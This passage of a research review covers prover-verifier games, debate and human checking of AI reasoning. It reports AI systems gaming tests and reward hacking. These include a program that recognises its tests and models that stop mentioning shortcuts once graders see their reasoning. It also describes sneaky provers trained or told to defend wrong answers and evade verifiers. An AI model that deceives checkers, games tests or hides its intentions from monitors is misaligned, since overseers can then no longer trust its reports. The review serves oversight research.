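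Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that if the two models are very similar, the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Another possible reason is that a strong verifier can work out the answer from a messy solution, so the prover gains little by writing clearly. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, and they say poor settings could explain the failures at other sizes.

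These results suggest that the method will become harder to use as models improve. It is useful only when the prover's strength relative to the verifier's is within a certain range, so a much stronger prover would presumably need a stronger verifier. If that verifier eventually becomes more capable than the people it stands in for, they may no longer be able to check the solutions it can.

### Later versions of the game

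Kim and Lee built a small version of the game with openly available models, using a 7-billion-parameter prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. In their main design, the prover rewrites solutions from another model already trained to solve the problems. As in the original experiment, the sneaky role needed more steps in the second round than in the first to find convincing incorrect solutions. They report that the helpful role's solutions generally became shorter and more structured. They did not test whether people found these solutions easier to check, and two rounds are too few to show whether the verifier would have kept improving.

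Hammond and Adam-Day tried the approach on code. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini acted as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. They inserted a bug into half the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. Following Kirchner and colleagues, they retrained the models from scratch in each of eight rounds. In every version of the game they tried, including the original with a single message, the verifier became modestly more accurate than one trained alone. But the verifier trained alone rejected too many programs. A different training scheme corrected this and made it much more accurate, while changing the other verifiers little on average. Some of the apparent benefit of having a prover therefore came from comparing against a poorly trained verifier.

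Other work keeps the sneaky role but uses it mainly to produce better checkers. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator corrupts correct reasoning steps, while a second model learns to judge whether each step is correct. As the judge improves, the generator has to find subtler errors. *SPC* (2025) trains a similar "sneaky generator" against a critic.

Training on single steps requires a way to tell whether an altered step is really wrong, which the final answer does not directly show. *SPC* has a language model finish the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. It keeps the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. People do not have to label each step, but the correct final answer must be known. The method also discards subtle errors that the model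 sometimes recovers from, and these may be among the errors that readers most need help noticing.

Yu and colleagues added a reward for sufficient reasoning to the outcome reward, and their method needs no sneaky role. This makes it simpler than a game run in rounds and avoids training a model to deceive. The added reward did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do at all, because it gives no new information about how to solve them. The outcome reward discourages wrong answers, but neither reward trains the checker, so the checker doesn't learn to reject a wrong answer that comes with a clear and persuasive argument.

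## What does legibility cost in accuracy?

Kirchner and colleagues found that the prover trained in their game solved fewer problems than the same model trained only for correct answers. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, a term that builds on Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

Leike uses "alignment tax" for any extra effort or money, delay in release, or loss of performance that comes from making an AI system safer or more useful to people. The legibility tax is a loss of performance, in which a model scores lower on some ability after being trained for legibility. A performance tax can also be negative. For example, people on average preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

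The cost of a lower test score is hard to estimate, so Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing would restore the lost performance. If a model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, this extra computing, or "tax", is 100%. He thinks that even 10% might be too much for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. A much higher tax could be acceptable for safety research done by AI. If this research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% raises its cost to 11%.

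### Half of the gain

OpenAI reports that training with the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at 60% with the game and 80% without it, which implies a starting point of about 40%. The checkable model therefore gave about twice as many wrong answers as the model trained only for correctness. By Leike's second measure, the tax would be at least about 100%, because the checkable model would need at least two attempts per problem to match the other model's accuracy. Two independent attempts at 60% each would include a correct answer 84% of the time, but someone would have to pick it out, and a model's attempts tend to fail on the same problems.

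A reader may accept this loss if the solutions are easier to check. Suppose the reader misjudges 15% of the checkable model's solutions and 30% of the other model's, whether they are right or wrong. (These rates are invented, but OpenAI did find that errors nearly doubled.) Out of 100 solutions from each model, the reader would get:

| | Checkable model | Model trained only for correctness |
|---|---|---|
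| Correct solutions | 60 | 80 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 51 | 56 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 89% | 90% |

At these rates the tax cancels the benefit, because the reader accepts as many wrong answers as before and fewer correct ones. Legibility is worthwhile if it lets the reader check much more reliably. If more time reduced the reader's error rate on the clear solutions to 5%, the reader would accept 57 correct solutions and 2 wrong ones, so 97% of the accepted solutions would be correct. More time would help less with unintelligible solutions.

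Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the model used its chain of thought both to find the answer and to justify it to the verifier. Someone solving a hard problem may try several approaches and go back over doubtful steps, but a reader who wants to check the result needs only the argument that worked. Rewarding the model for convincing text may therefore discourage writing that helps it get the answer right.

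The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was also learning to give wrong answers as the sneaky prover. That part of the loss would come from this training method, not from legibility itself. When Yu and colleagues combined rewards for correct answers and sufficient reasoning, final accuracy stayed about the same, which also suggests that the loss is avoidable, at least by their measure of legibility.

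The researchers also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training early, when the model was less accurate but still easy to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose the moment. That option makes the game look less valuable. A fairer test of the game would compare its final model with an equally accurate early version of the correctness-only model, to see which model's solutions people judged better.

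### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues proposed using one model to solve problems and another to make the solutions legible, and Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They first train a solver with an outcome reward and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a weaker verifier to check.

This required a change to the definition of completeness. The original version demands that the prover be right about every problem, so a single wrong answer disqualifies a model, however clear its other solutions are. Kim and Lee make the condition apply only to correct solutions. Using the same symbols as before, where C is 1 for a correct final answer and v is the verifier's verdict, their conditions are:

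- Completeness: for every problem x, if C(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every text z, if C(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0.

Under these conditions, a prover that is always wrong counts as checkable, because it satisfies completeness automatically. Accuracy has to come from the solver, and the translator has to keep the solver's final answer. Kim and Lee call a translator that does so "faithful". This is a much weaker property than faithfulness of reasoning, because two texts can use different reasoning to conclude that Shawna's father is 45.

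As in the original game, the model being trained plays two roles. The faithful translator τ tries to write a convincing solution that ends in the solver's answer. The sneaky translator τ′ tries to write a convincing solution that ends in a wrong answer. It also receives the correct answer y, so it doesn't have to solve the problem in order to know what to avoid. If s is the solver's solution, and A(s, z) is 1 when the text z has the same final answer as s and 0 otherwise, the translator maximizes

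R_T = ½ E[r(v(x, τ(s)), A(s, τ(s)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, τ′(s, y)), 1 − C(x, τ′(s, y)))].

The reward r and the verifier's objective work as in the original game, so any text that suits its role still receives a higher reward than any text that doesn't. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the players are in equilibrium if and only if the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the two conditions above hold.

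The new case in the proof is a problem the solver gets wrong. Suppose it concludes that Shawna's father is 36, when the correct answer is 45. The faithful translator has to argue for 36, because it would receive less reward for switching to 45, even if the verifier fully accepted the correction. Both roles then try to convince the verifier of a wrong answer. At equilibrium the verifier rejects 36, so the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. As before, the guarantee depends on a verifier that could in principle classify every solution perfectly.

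In practice Kim and Lee adapted the signed relative reward, which weakens the faithful translator's incentive to defend mistakes. This reward penalizes every rewrite that scores below average. Above-average rewrites earn more the more convincing they are when the solver is right. When the solver is wrong, the sign reverses for these rewrites, so a very convincing defence of 36 earns less than one that is only slightly better than average. The translator still cannot correct the solver, so the system can be more accurate than the solver only by accident.

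### What the translator achieved

Kim and Lee used 16,000 GSM8K-type problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models. They trained the translator for eight rounds and measured accuracy on 1,024 new problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver after training | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

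The translator gave the same answer as the solver on 99.8% of the test problems and changed it on about two. The ordinary method achieved only about a quarter of the solver's improvement.

That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of a translator. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution immediately, whereas the translator could draw on the solver's existing reasoning. Kim and Lee acknowledge that being unable to reason first may be another main cause of the ordinary method's low accuracy. A prover that could reason privately before writing its solution might have done much better without a separate translator. Their version of the ordinary method also differed from the original in several ways, including the learning algorithm and the scaling of the reward. They stopped training in the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful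 one.

The solver and the translator both started from a small version of Llama 2, which was released in 2023 and was already old by 2026. A model that starts out solving 9.6% of grade-school problems has much more to learn than one that already solves nearly all of them, so a current model could lose a very different amount of accuracy to legibility.

The near-perfect agreement is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Kim and Lee give the faithful translator the solver's final answer and instruct it to end with that answer. The translator can do this by copying a number, whether or not its steps lead to that number.

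One of their published examples has this fault. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The trained solver correctly calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the translator wrote a wordy solution that included both steps. After eight rounds, it writes a shorter one that calculates 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has almost identical working but gives the answer as 126. The verifier can tell the two apart only by working out that the problem requires one more step.

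Most readers could supply this addition, and one example does not show how often the translator drops a step. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they did not report how often the verifier accepted wrong translations. They have good evidence that a translator can preserve a solver's accuracy, but much less evidence that its translations are legible.

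The translator does not remove every kind of tax, either. It is as large as the solver, and Kim and Lee allowed each to write up to 2,048 tokens. If rewriting a solution takes about as much computing as finding it, the tax by Leike's second measure is about 100%. A user could reduce this by requesting translations only for the answers they intend to check.

### A justification written afterwards

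One objection is that a translator receives an answer and justifies it after the fact. Kim and Lee instruct the faithful translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward compares only the final answers. If a different argument convinces the verifier more easily, training favors that argument.

As with the path through the maze, this matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, as long as the check is sound. Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, correctness matters more than understanding the model.

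The objection is more serious when the reader can check only part of the answer. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and it writes one that recognises those tests and returns the expected results. If the model's reasoning mentions this plan, anyone who reads it will know that passing the tests doesn't show that the program works. Rewarding a translator for being convincing gives it no incentive to mention the plan. If the translator leaves it out, the reader has to find the trick in the code.

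A developer can address this by keeping both texts, using the translation to check the answer and the solver's own reasoning to look for signs of misconduct. The second use depends on the reasoning continuing to reveal the model's intentions. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to be legible could encourage a model to hide them, and give this as another reason to prefer a translator.

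### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that bears on this warning. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analyzed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. It looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which someone relying on its reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

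In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably had made the model stop mentioning them, although Google's evidence comes from one small run.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* suggests why ungraded reasoning tends to be informative. If training never penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning, the model has no incentive to conceal anything, and training favors whatever reasoning helps it reach a good final answer. Once a grader scores the reasoning, the model can also increase its reward by leaving out whatever the grader penalizes.

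The damage may not always be this large. OpenAI investigated a case where it had graded reasoning by mistake and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake had added. Anthropic made a similar mistake in around 8% of the training episodes of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this significantly weakens the case for treating that model's reasoning as a guide to its intentions.

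Some ways of training a model's reasoning may even make it more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that had high mutual information with the output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In three models whose reasoning had become a poor guide to their behavior, this restored most or all of what a monitor could learn from the reasoning. The gains were accompanied by more faithful reasoning. Their reward favors reasoning that reveals what the model will do, whereas the pressure in Google's run seems to have favored reasoning that did not mention shortcuts. A verifier's score in a prover-verifier game favors text that the verifier rates as correct, which could lead a model to leave out signs of uncertainty.

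With a translator, the verifier's score affects only the rewritten solution. The outcome reward, which made Kirchner and colleagues' model unintelligible, still shapes the solver's reasoning. Larger models may also write down less of what they do. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it out, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their reasoning. A translator for such a model would have to find the missing steps itself, so it might need to be nearly as capable as the solver.

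## Does it help if the checker can ask questions?

A long explanation can be hard to check even when every step is easy, because a reader with limited time can look at only some of the steps. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the reader checks 20 at random, they will miss the mistake 98% of the time. A reader who can question the writer might do better by asking for more detail wherever the argument seems weak, but only if somebody can tell where the weak point is.

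### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate, in which two opponents argue for different answers before a less knowledgeable judge. People played all three roles, and the questions were physics problems. The debaters break a claim into smaller claims and continue with one of those until they reach something the judge can decide. The tests ran into the obfuscated arguments problem, where a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

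A simplified version of one of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Suppose a model claims that this number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors, which nobody is known to have found. The model splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but if an opponent could always tell which, it could find the factor by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges. After ten rounds of halving there are 1,024 ranges, so a judge who picks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the one with the factor. Even then the judge couldn't confirm it, because the range would be far too large to search.

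Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. But they give another method that needs no number theory. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. The first step is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because a true statement does not imply a false one. The debater can defend each step in the same way with another uncertain statement, which gives four steps of which exactly one is false, then eight, and so on. As far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied.

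The judge cannot reject every long argument in which each step is necessary, because honest arguments can look the same. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a large argument deserves trust only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one, or if the conclusion would hold unless there were many flaws.

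### Questions that a false claim will probably fail

In an interactive proof, the verifier chooses questions that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the prover answers. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by moving its dots without changing which dots are joined. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, although both have six dots, six lines and two lines at every dot. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by listing which dot in one matches which dot in the other, but there is no equally obvious list for showing that they are not.

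Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles the labels on its dots, and asks which graph it started from. If the claim is true, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and is right half the time. The prover therefore has a 1/2^10 chance, less than 0.1%, of answering ten questions correctly when the claim is false. The verifier doesn't have to understand why the graphs differ, but it must keep the coin tosses secret.

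Zhang and colleagues use a similar test for multiplying matrices, known as Freivalds' check. Suppose a model has multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices and one of the 400 numbers in its answer is wrong. Checking one number at random would find the mistake with probability 1/400. Freivalds' check adds up a random set of columns and compares the total with the correct one, which the verifier can calculate without multiplying the whole matrices. The total is wrong whenever the set includes the column with the mistake, which happens half the time. Five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications, compared with 15,600 for doing the multiplication again, and the reduction is greater for larger matrices. The check works because the columns are chosen at random, so a user can also run it on a finished answer without asking the model anything.

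Hammond and Adam-Day cite a theorem that an interactive proof lets a polynomial-time verifier check any answer a computer could work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer would take. But the theorem applies only if the problem is precisely stated, the prover can answer every legitimate question, and the verifier makes no mistakes.

A conversation between a person and a language model rarely meets these conditions. Nobody knows how often a false argument would fail even a sensible question such as "Does step 4 really follow?" An honest model can also make mistakes. If it answers each question about the graphs correctly 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only 60% of the time. If the verifier allows two mistakes, this rises to 99%, but then a prover who guesses will pass about 5% of the time. With 20 questions and up to four mistakes, the guesser's chance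 falls to 0.6% and the honest model still nearly always passes. So more questions can make up for occasional errors if the verifier knows how common they are and is willing to keep asking.

### Models that learn what to ask

Hammond and Adam-Day tested whether neural networks could learn to question a prover. They generated 10,000 random graphs with about ten dots each and limited the verifier so that it could not reliably tell by itself whether two graphs were isomorphic. A verifier that could exchange several messages with the prover learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, and interaction helped most when the verifier could not do the task alone.

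Verifiers trained with a single message from the prover did not improve, and neither did those with two provers. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple questioning strategy where the verifier picks a random dot in one graph and asks the prover for the matching dot in the other. If the prover only sends one message and receives none, the verifier cannot ask this question. The experiment shows that a network can discover a good question when one exists, but few practical problems have such a convenient question.

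The results were less clear in their experiment on checking Python programs for bugs. In two of the protocols, the verifier could question one or two cooperating provers over several rounds. These protocols did best at first, with accuracy about 11% higher than that of the verifier trained alone, but part of this lead arose because the lone verifier had been poorly trained. A different training scheme corrected this and also reduced the share of programs that each protocol's verifier misjudged on all ten attempts. Debate did particularly well on this measure. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that asking questions improves a verifier's average accuracy on code.

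### Questioning without training

*Trust but Verify* tests a procedure called prover-verifier deliberation on existing models, without training them for it. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with a short argument and three to five claims that the verifier can check separately. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim that seems weakest. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. This continues for up to 12 turns. The procedure treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

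Zhang and colleagues, who also wrote *Trust but Verify*, calculated how often the verifier accepted correct and incorrect first answers unchanged. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The last column gives the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Effect on the odds |
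|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 66.9% | 14.9% | × 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54.2% | 4.4% | × 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.0% | 32.1% | × 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73.5% | 36.9% | × 2.0 |

The factor of 12 is uncertain because GPT-5.4 gave only 45 wrong answers, and the verifier accepted two of them. The two papers also give different figures for the first pair. *Trust but Verify* reports that Haiku accepted 77% of the answers and that 84.2% of these were correct, while Zhang and colleagues report 55% and 93.5%. In both papers, accepted answers were much more accurate than the rest.

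On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were 7.1 points less accurate than the others. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 13.9 points less accurate to 0.1 points more. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate at all.

A verifier needs less knowledge to find a broken chain of reasoning, because it can ask how one step follows from another. Chemistry questions often need several linked steps. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 16% of GPT-5.4's chemistry answers, and all the answers it accepted were correct. It was probably too strict, since more than half of the answers it did not accept were also correct.

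Letting the checker ask questions was no more reliable than accepting an answer only when the model gives it every time it is asked. When Sonnet answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. A version of deliberation that made Haiku ask at least one question approved 65% of the answers, of which 89.9% were correct, and used about six model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods made different mistakes, however. Haiku rejected eight of the 12 wrong answers that Sonnet had given all eight times, and 96.3% of the answers that passed both tests were correct.

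In these runs the prover defended the answer it judged correct. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to argue for wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence. A difference this small could be due to chance.

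Both rates are lower than the 14.9% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, but this does not mean that deception is easier to catch. Sonnet makes honest mistakes on questions that are hard for it and probably for Haiku too, but when deceiving, it also had to defend wrong answers to easy questions. Sonnet also had no training against this verifier, unlike the sneaky provers in prover-verifier games.

### How many questions can a person manage?

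People get tired and misread things, so a review can have too many checks as well as too few. Zhang and colleagues analyse this under what they call the Effective Verifier assumption. It requires a known limit q on how often a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. It also requires a known minimum c for the chance that they do carry it out correctly, whatever the model has written, and enough rounds to reach a decision before they tire. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

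1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once these limits, multiplied together for all the checks, are no greater than the false acceptance rate they can tolerate.

For the 20 × 20 matrices, q is 1/2. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person carries out each check correctly about 99% of the time and that the model gives a usable response equally often. With five checks, the person accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. If the targets are at most 5% and at least 90%, four checks are too few to guarantee the first and six are too many to guarantee the second. They also assume that someone who checks the product by doing the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, which is too low to meet the 5% target. This comparison depends on the assumed error rates, since that single check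 would also meet both targets if the multiplication were somewhat easier.

Smaller checks do not always make a review manageable. In another example, a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 100 requirements for having no conflicts. If the organizer checks requirements at random and does each check correctly 90% of the time, they need 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a schedule with a conflict below 5%. If they use four of every five checks to follow up whatever looks suspicious, the number rises to 1,663, because those follow-ups have no guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict. It would be better to check all 100 requirements once.

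Zhang and colleagues did not test any of this with people. They also leave open whether a conversation is more useful than a document containing the same evidence. To find out, they propose giving one group of reviewers a single large check, a second group a series of small checks with all the evidence provided, and a third group the same small checks with evidence on request.

### Conclusions that survive a few mistakes

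Obfuscated arguments remain a problem for all these methods, because random checks will rarely find the false step and no question can lead to it if nobody knows where it is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which the opponent does not have to find the false step. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a person judges the last one.

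Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into four ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If neither the prover nor the estimator knows which range contains the factor, the estimator can give each claim a 75% chance of being true. If a judge could settle one claim immediately, the prover could pick a claim and say that 75% is too low. It would gain 0.25 in the three cases out of four where the claim is true and lose 0.75 in the fourth, so its average gain would be zero. The prover can come out ahead on average only if it knows more about the ranges than the estimator does.

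Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a version of completeness and soundness for this game. Let d be the number of rounds after the first claim, q the number of smaller claims in each round, and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

- Completeness: if the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument has sensitivity ρ, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
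- Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator that limits its average reward to P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P(correct) is the share of problems on which the prover's answer is right. A smaller η requires a larger estimator.

(The first condition allows for a small share of problems on which the assumptions fail. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier one defined sensitivity.)

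The guarantee is most useful for arguments with a small ρ. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. If an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 100. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, ρ^d is about a thousand when ρ is 4 and ten billion when ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, and use this kind of debate for the rest.

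The protocol deals with obfuscation by not rewarding arguments that are too delicate, even correct ones, so a true claim can lose if the prover knows only a delicate argument for it. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the construction needs access to the true answers. The limit on the estimator's size grows by a factor of more than eight with each additional claim per round, so q has to stay small. The guarantee concerns average rewards in training, so a user with a single answer cannot rely on the judge having picked the right side.

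Debate also needs a second model about as capable as the first. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one prover can be enough under a related condition. The paper studies computations that consult human judgement, which classical interactive proofs cannot handle because nobody can write a person's judgement down as a mathematical procedure. The verifier may have to check every judgement if the result depends on all of them being right, but it can check a sample if the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of them change. In one of the paper's protocols, which is secure against provers with limited computing power, the sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε and not with the total number of judgements.

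An example that Chen and colleagues take from earlier work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras shows how demanding this condition is. A model writes a long legal contract, which is correct only if people would approve every passage. Changing the verdict on one passage changes the result, so the contract does not meet the condition. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against one person's misjudgement, but one bad clause among hundreds still makes the contract bad, and a small sample of clauses will probably miss it.

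## Do explanations help people find errors in mathematical solutions?

When readers cannot question the writer, the layout of an explanation may affect how many errors they notice. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this by showing students the same kind of reasoning in four layouts (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2025).

### Four layouts

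The solutions were to GSM8K problems and had four to seven steps each. One such problem describes a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and asks for the area in square feet. The layouts were:

- Plain text, with the steps in ordinary paragraphs.
- Stepwise text, where the reader reveals one block at a time.
- Pseudo-code, with a line for each quantity, such as "width_feet = width_inches / 12".
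- A graph, where lines join each quantity to the ones calculated from it. A width of 60 inches leads to 5 feet, a length of 120 inches leads to 10 feet, and the two lead to 50 square feet.

The last three layouts also placed the problem beside the solution, summarized its facts and gave each quantity its own color.

The layout of an explanation can make a gap in its reasoning easier to see. The project page of the same name (2026) has a short stepwise example that converts the width to 5 feet and then multiplies 5 by 10. It never converts the length, so a reader could mistake the 10 for the number of tiles along the width. The pseudo-code and the graph show the length in feet on its own line or in its own box.

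Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four who were unusually fast or slow. Each student used one layout and judged ten solutions, naming the faulty step in any solution they rejected. The students took only about a minute per solution, although they had no time limit, unlike Kirchner and colleagues' contractors.

| Layout | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Average time |
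|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students did significantly better with each interactive layout than with plain text, though the result for stepwise text was only just significant (p = 0.047). The differences in accuracy and time among the three interactive layouts could be due to chance. The paper gives the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time. At least two of these are probably misprints, but the paper reports separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of layouts.

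The experiment does not show which feature helped. The summary of the problem may have helped as much as the graph, because readers can compare each step with it. This would help them notice, for example, that a solution had used the father's multiplier for Shawna's age. But a language model wrote the summaries too, and outside an experiment a summary could repeat the solution's misreading of the problem.

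### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Only one of the ten solutions each student judged was correct. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, which is better than the average for any layout. A layout could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious.

The scores put limits on the false acceptance rate. Students using plain text scored 73.5%, so they accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong solutions. The rate is 18% if they rejected every correct solution and 29% if they accepted every correct one. For students using the graph, the range is 5% to 16%, so they accepted fewer wrong solutions however they treated the correct ones. They were also better at identifying the faulty step, which would not be explained by a greater tendency to reject solutions alone.

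False alarms, where a reader rejects a correct solution, are much harder to assess from this experiment because each student saw only one correct solution, which leaves about 31 judgements per layout. False alarms matter because current models solve nearly all problems of this kind. If a model solves 95 of 100 problems correctly and a reader rejects 20% of the correct solutions, the reader will reject 19 correct solutions and at most 5 wrong ones. Students who find errors in almost everything they read may also look harder for them than users who rarely find any.

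Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted each student to see all nine types of error, and thought that including nine correct solutions as well would be too tiring. They could have kept to ten solutions by giving each student five correct ones and only some of the error types.

The nine types of error were wrong calculations, miscounts, values that did not match the problem, contradictions, missing steps, invented information, faulty unit conversions, wrong operations and confused formulas. Accuracy tended to be higher with the interactive layouts for most types, but the differences between layouts were not significant for any type. Zhou and colleagues infer that the benefit extends across types of error. The evidence for this is weak because each student saw only one error of each type, which gave about 31 judgements per layout for each type. With so few judgements, even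 a gap as large as the overall difference between plain text and the graph would usually not be significant.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing steps were the hardest errors for people to detect in a model's reasoning, because readers assumed the writer had left out something obvious. Participants also trusted the model mainly when they agreed with its verdict, even if they had missed a flaw in the reasoning.

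Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured false alarms directly by having 50 people judge six kinds of explanation written by GPT-5, some with an inserted error. Ordinary step-by-step text did best, with readers raising false alarms on 7.7% of correct explanations and finding the faulty step in 95.5% of those with an error. The figures were 19.2% and 57.1% when the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and 20.8% and 90.5% when it divided the problem into smaller ones. Yet the format with a plan was the most popular overall, and people most often chose the one with smaller problems as best for locating errors.

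The two experiments changed different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the advantage of structured layouts. Zhou and colleagues rearranged a solution, whereas Lim and colleagues had the model write a new one for each format, so length and wording changed too. A plan also gives the reader more text to check. The false alarm rates are imprecise because each person checked each format for errors only once. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could come from as few as 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24. Each person also saw all six explanations of the same problem, so a correct one could have helped them find the error in another.

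### Explanations that persuade

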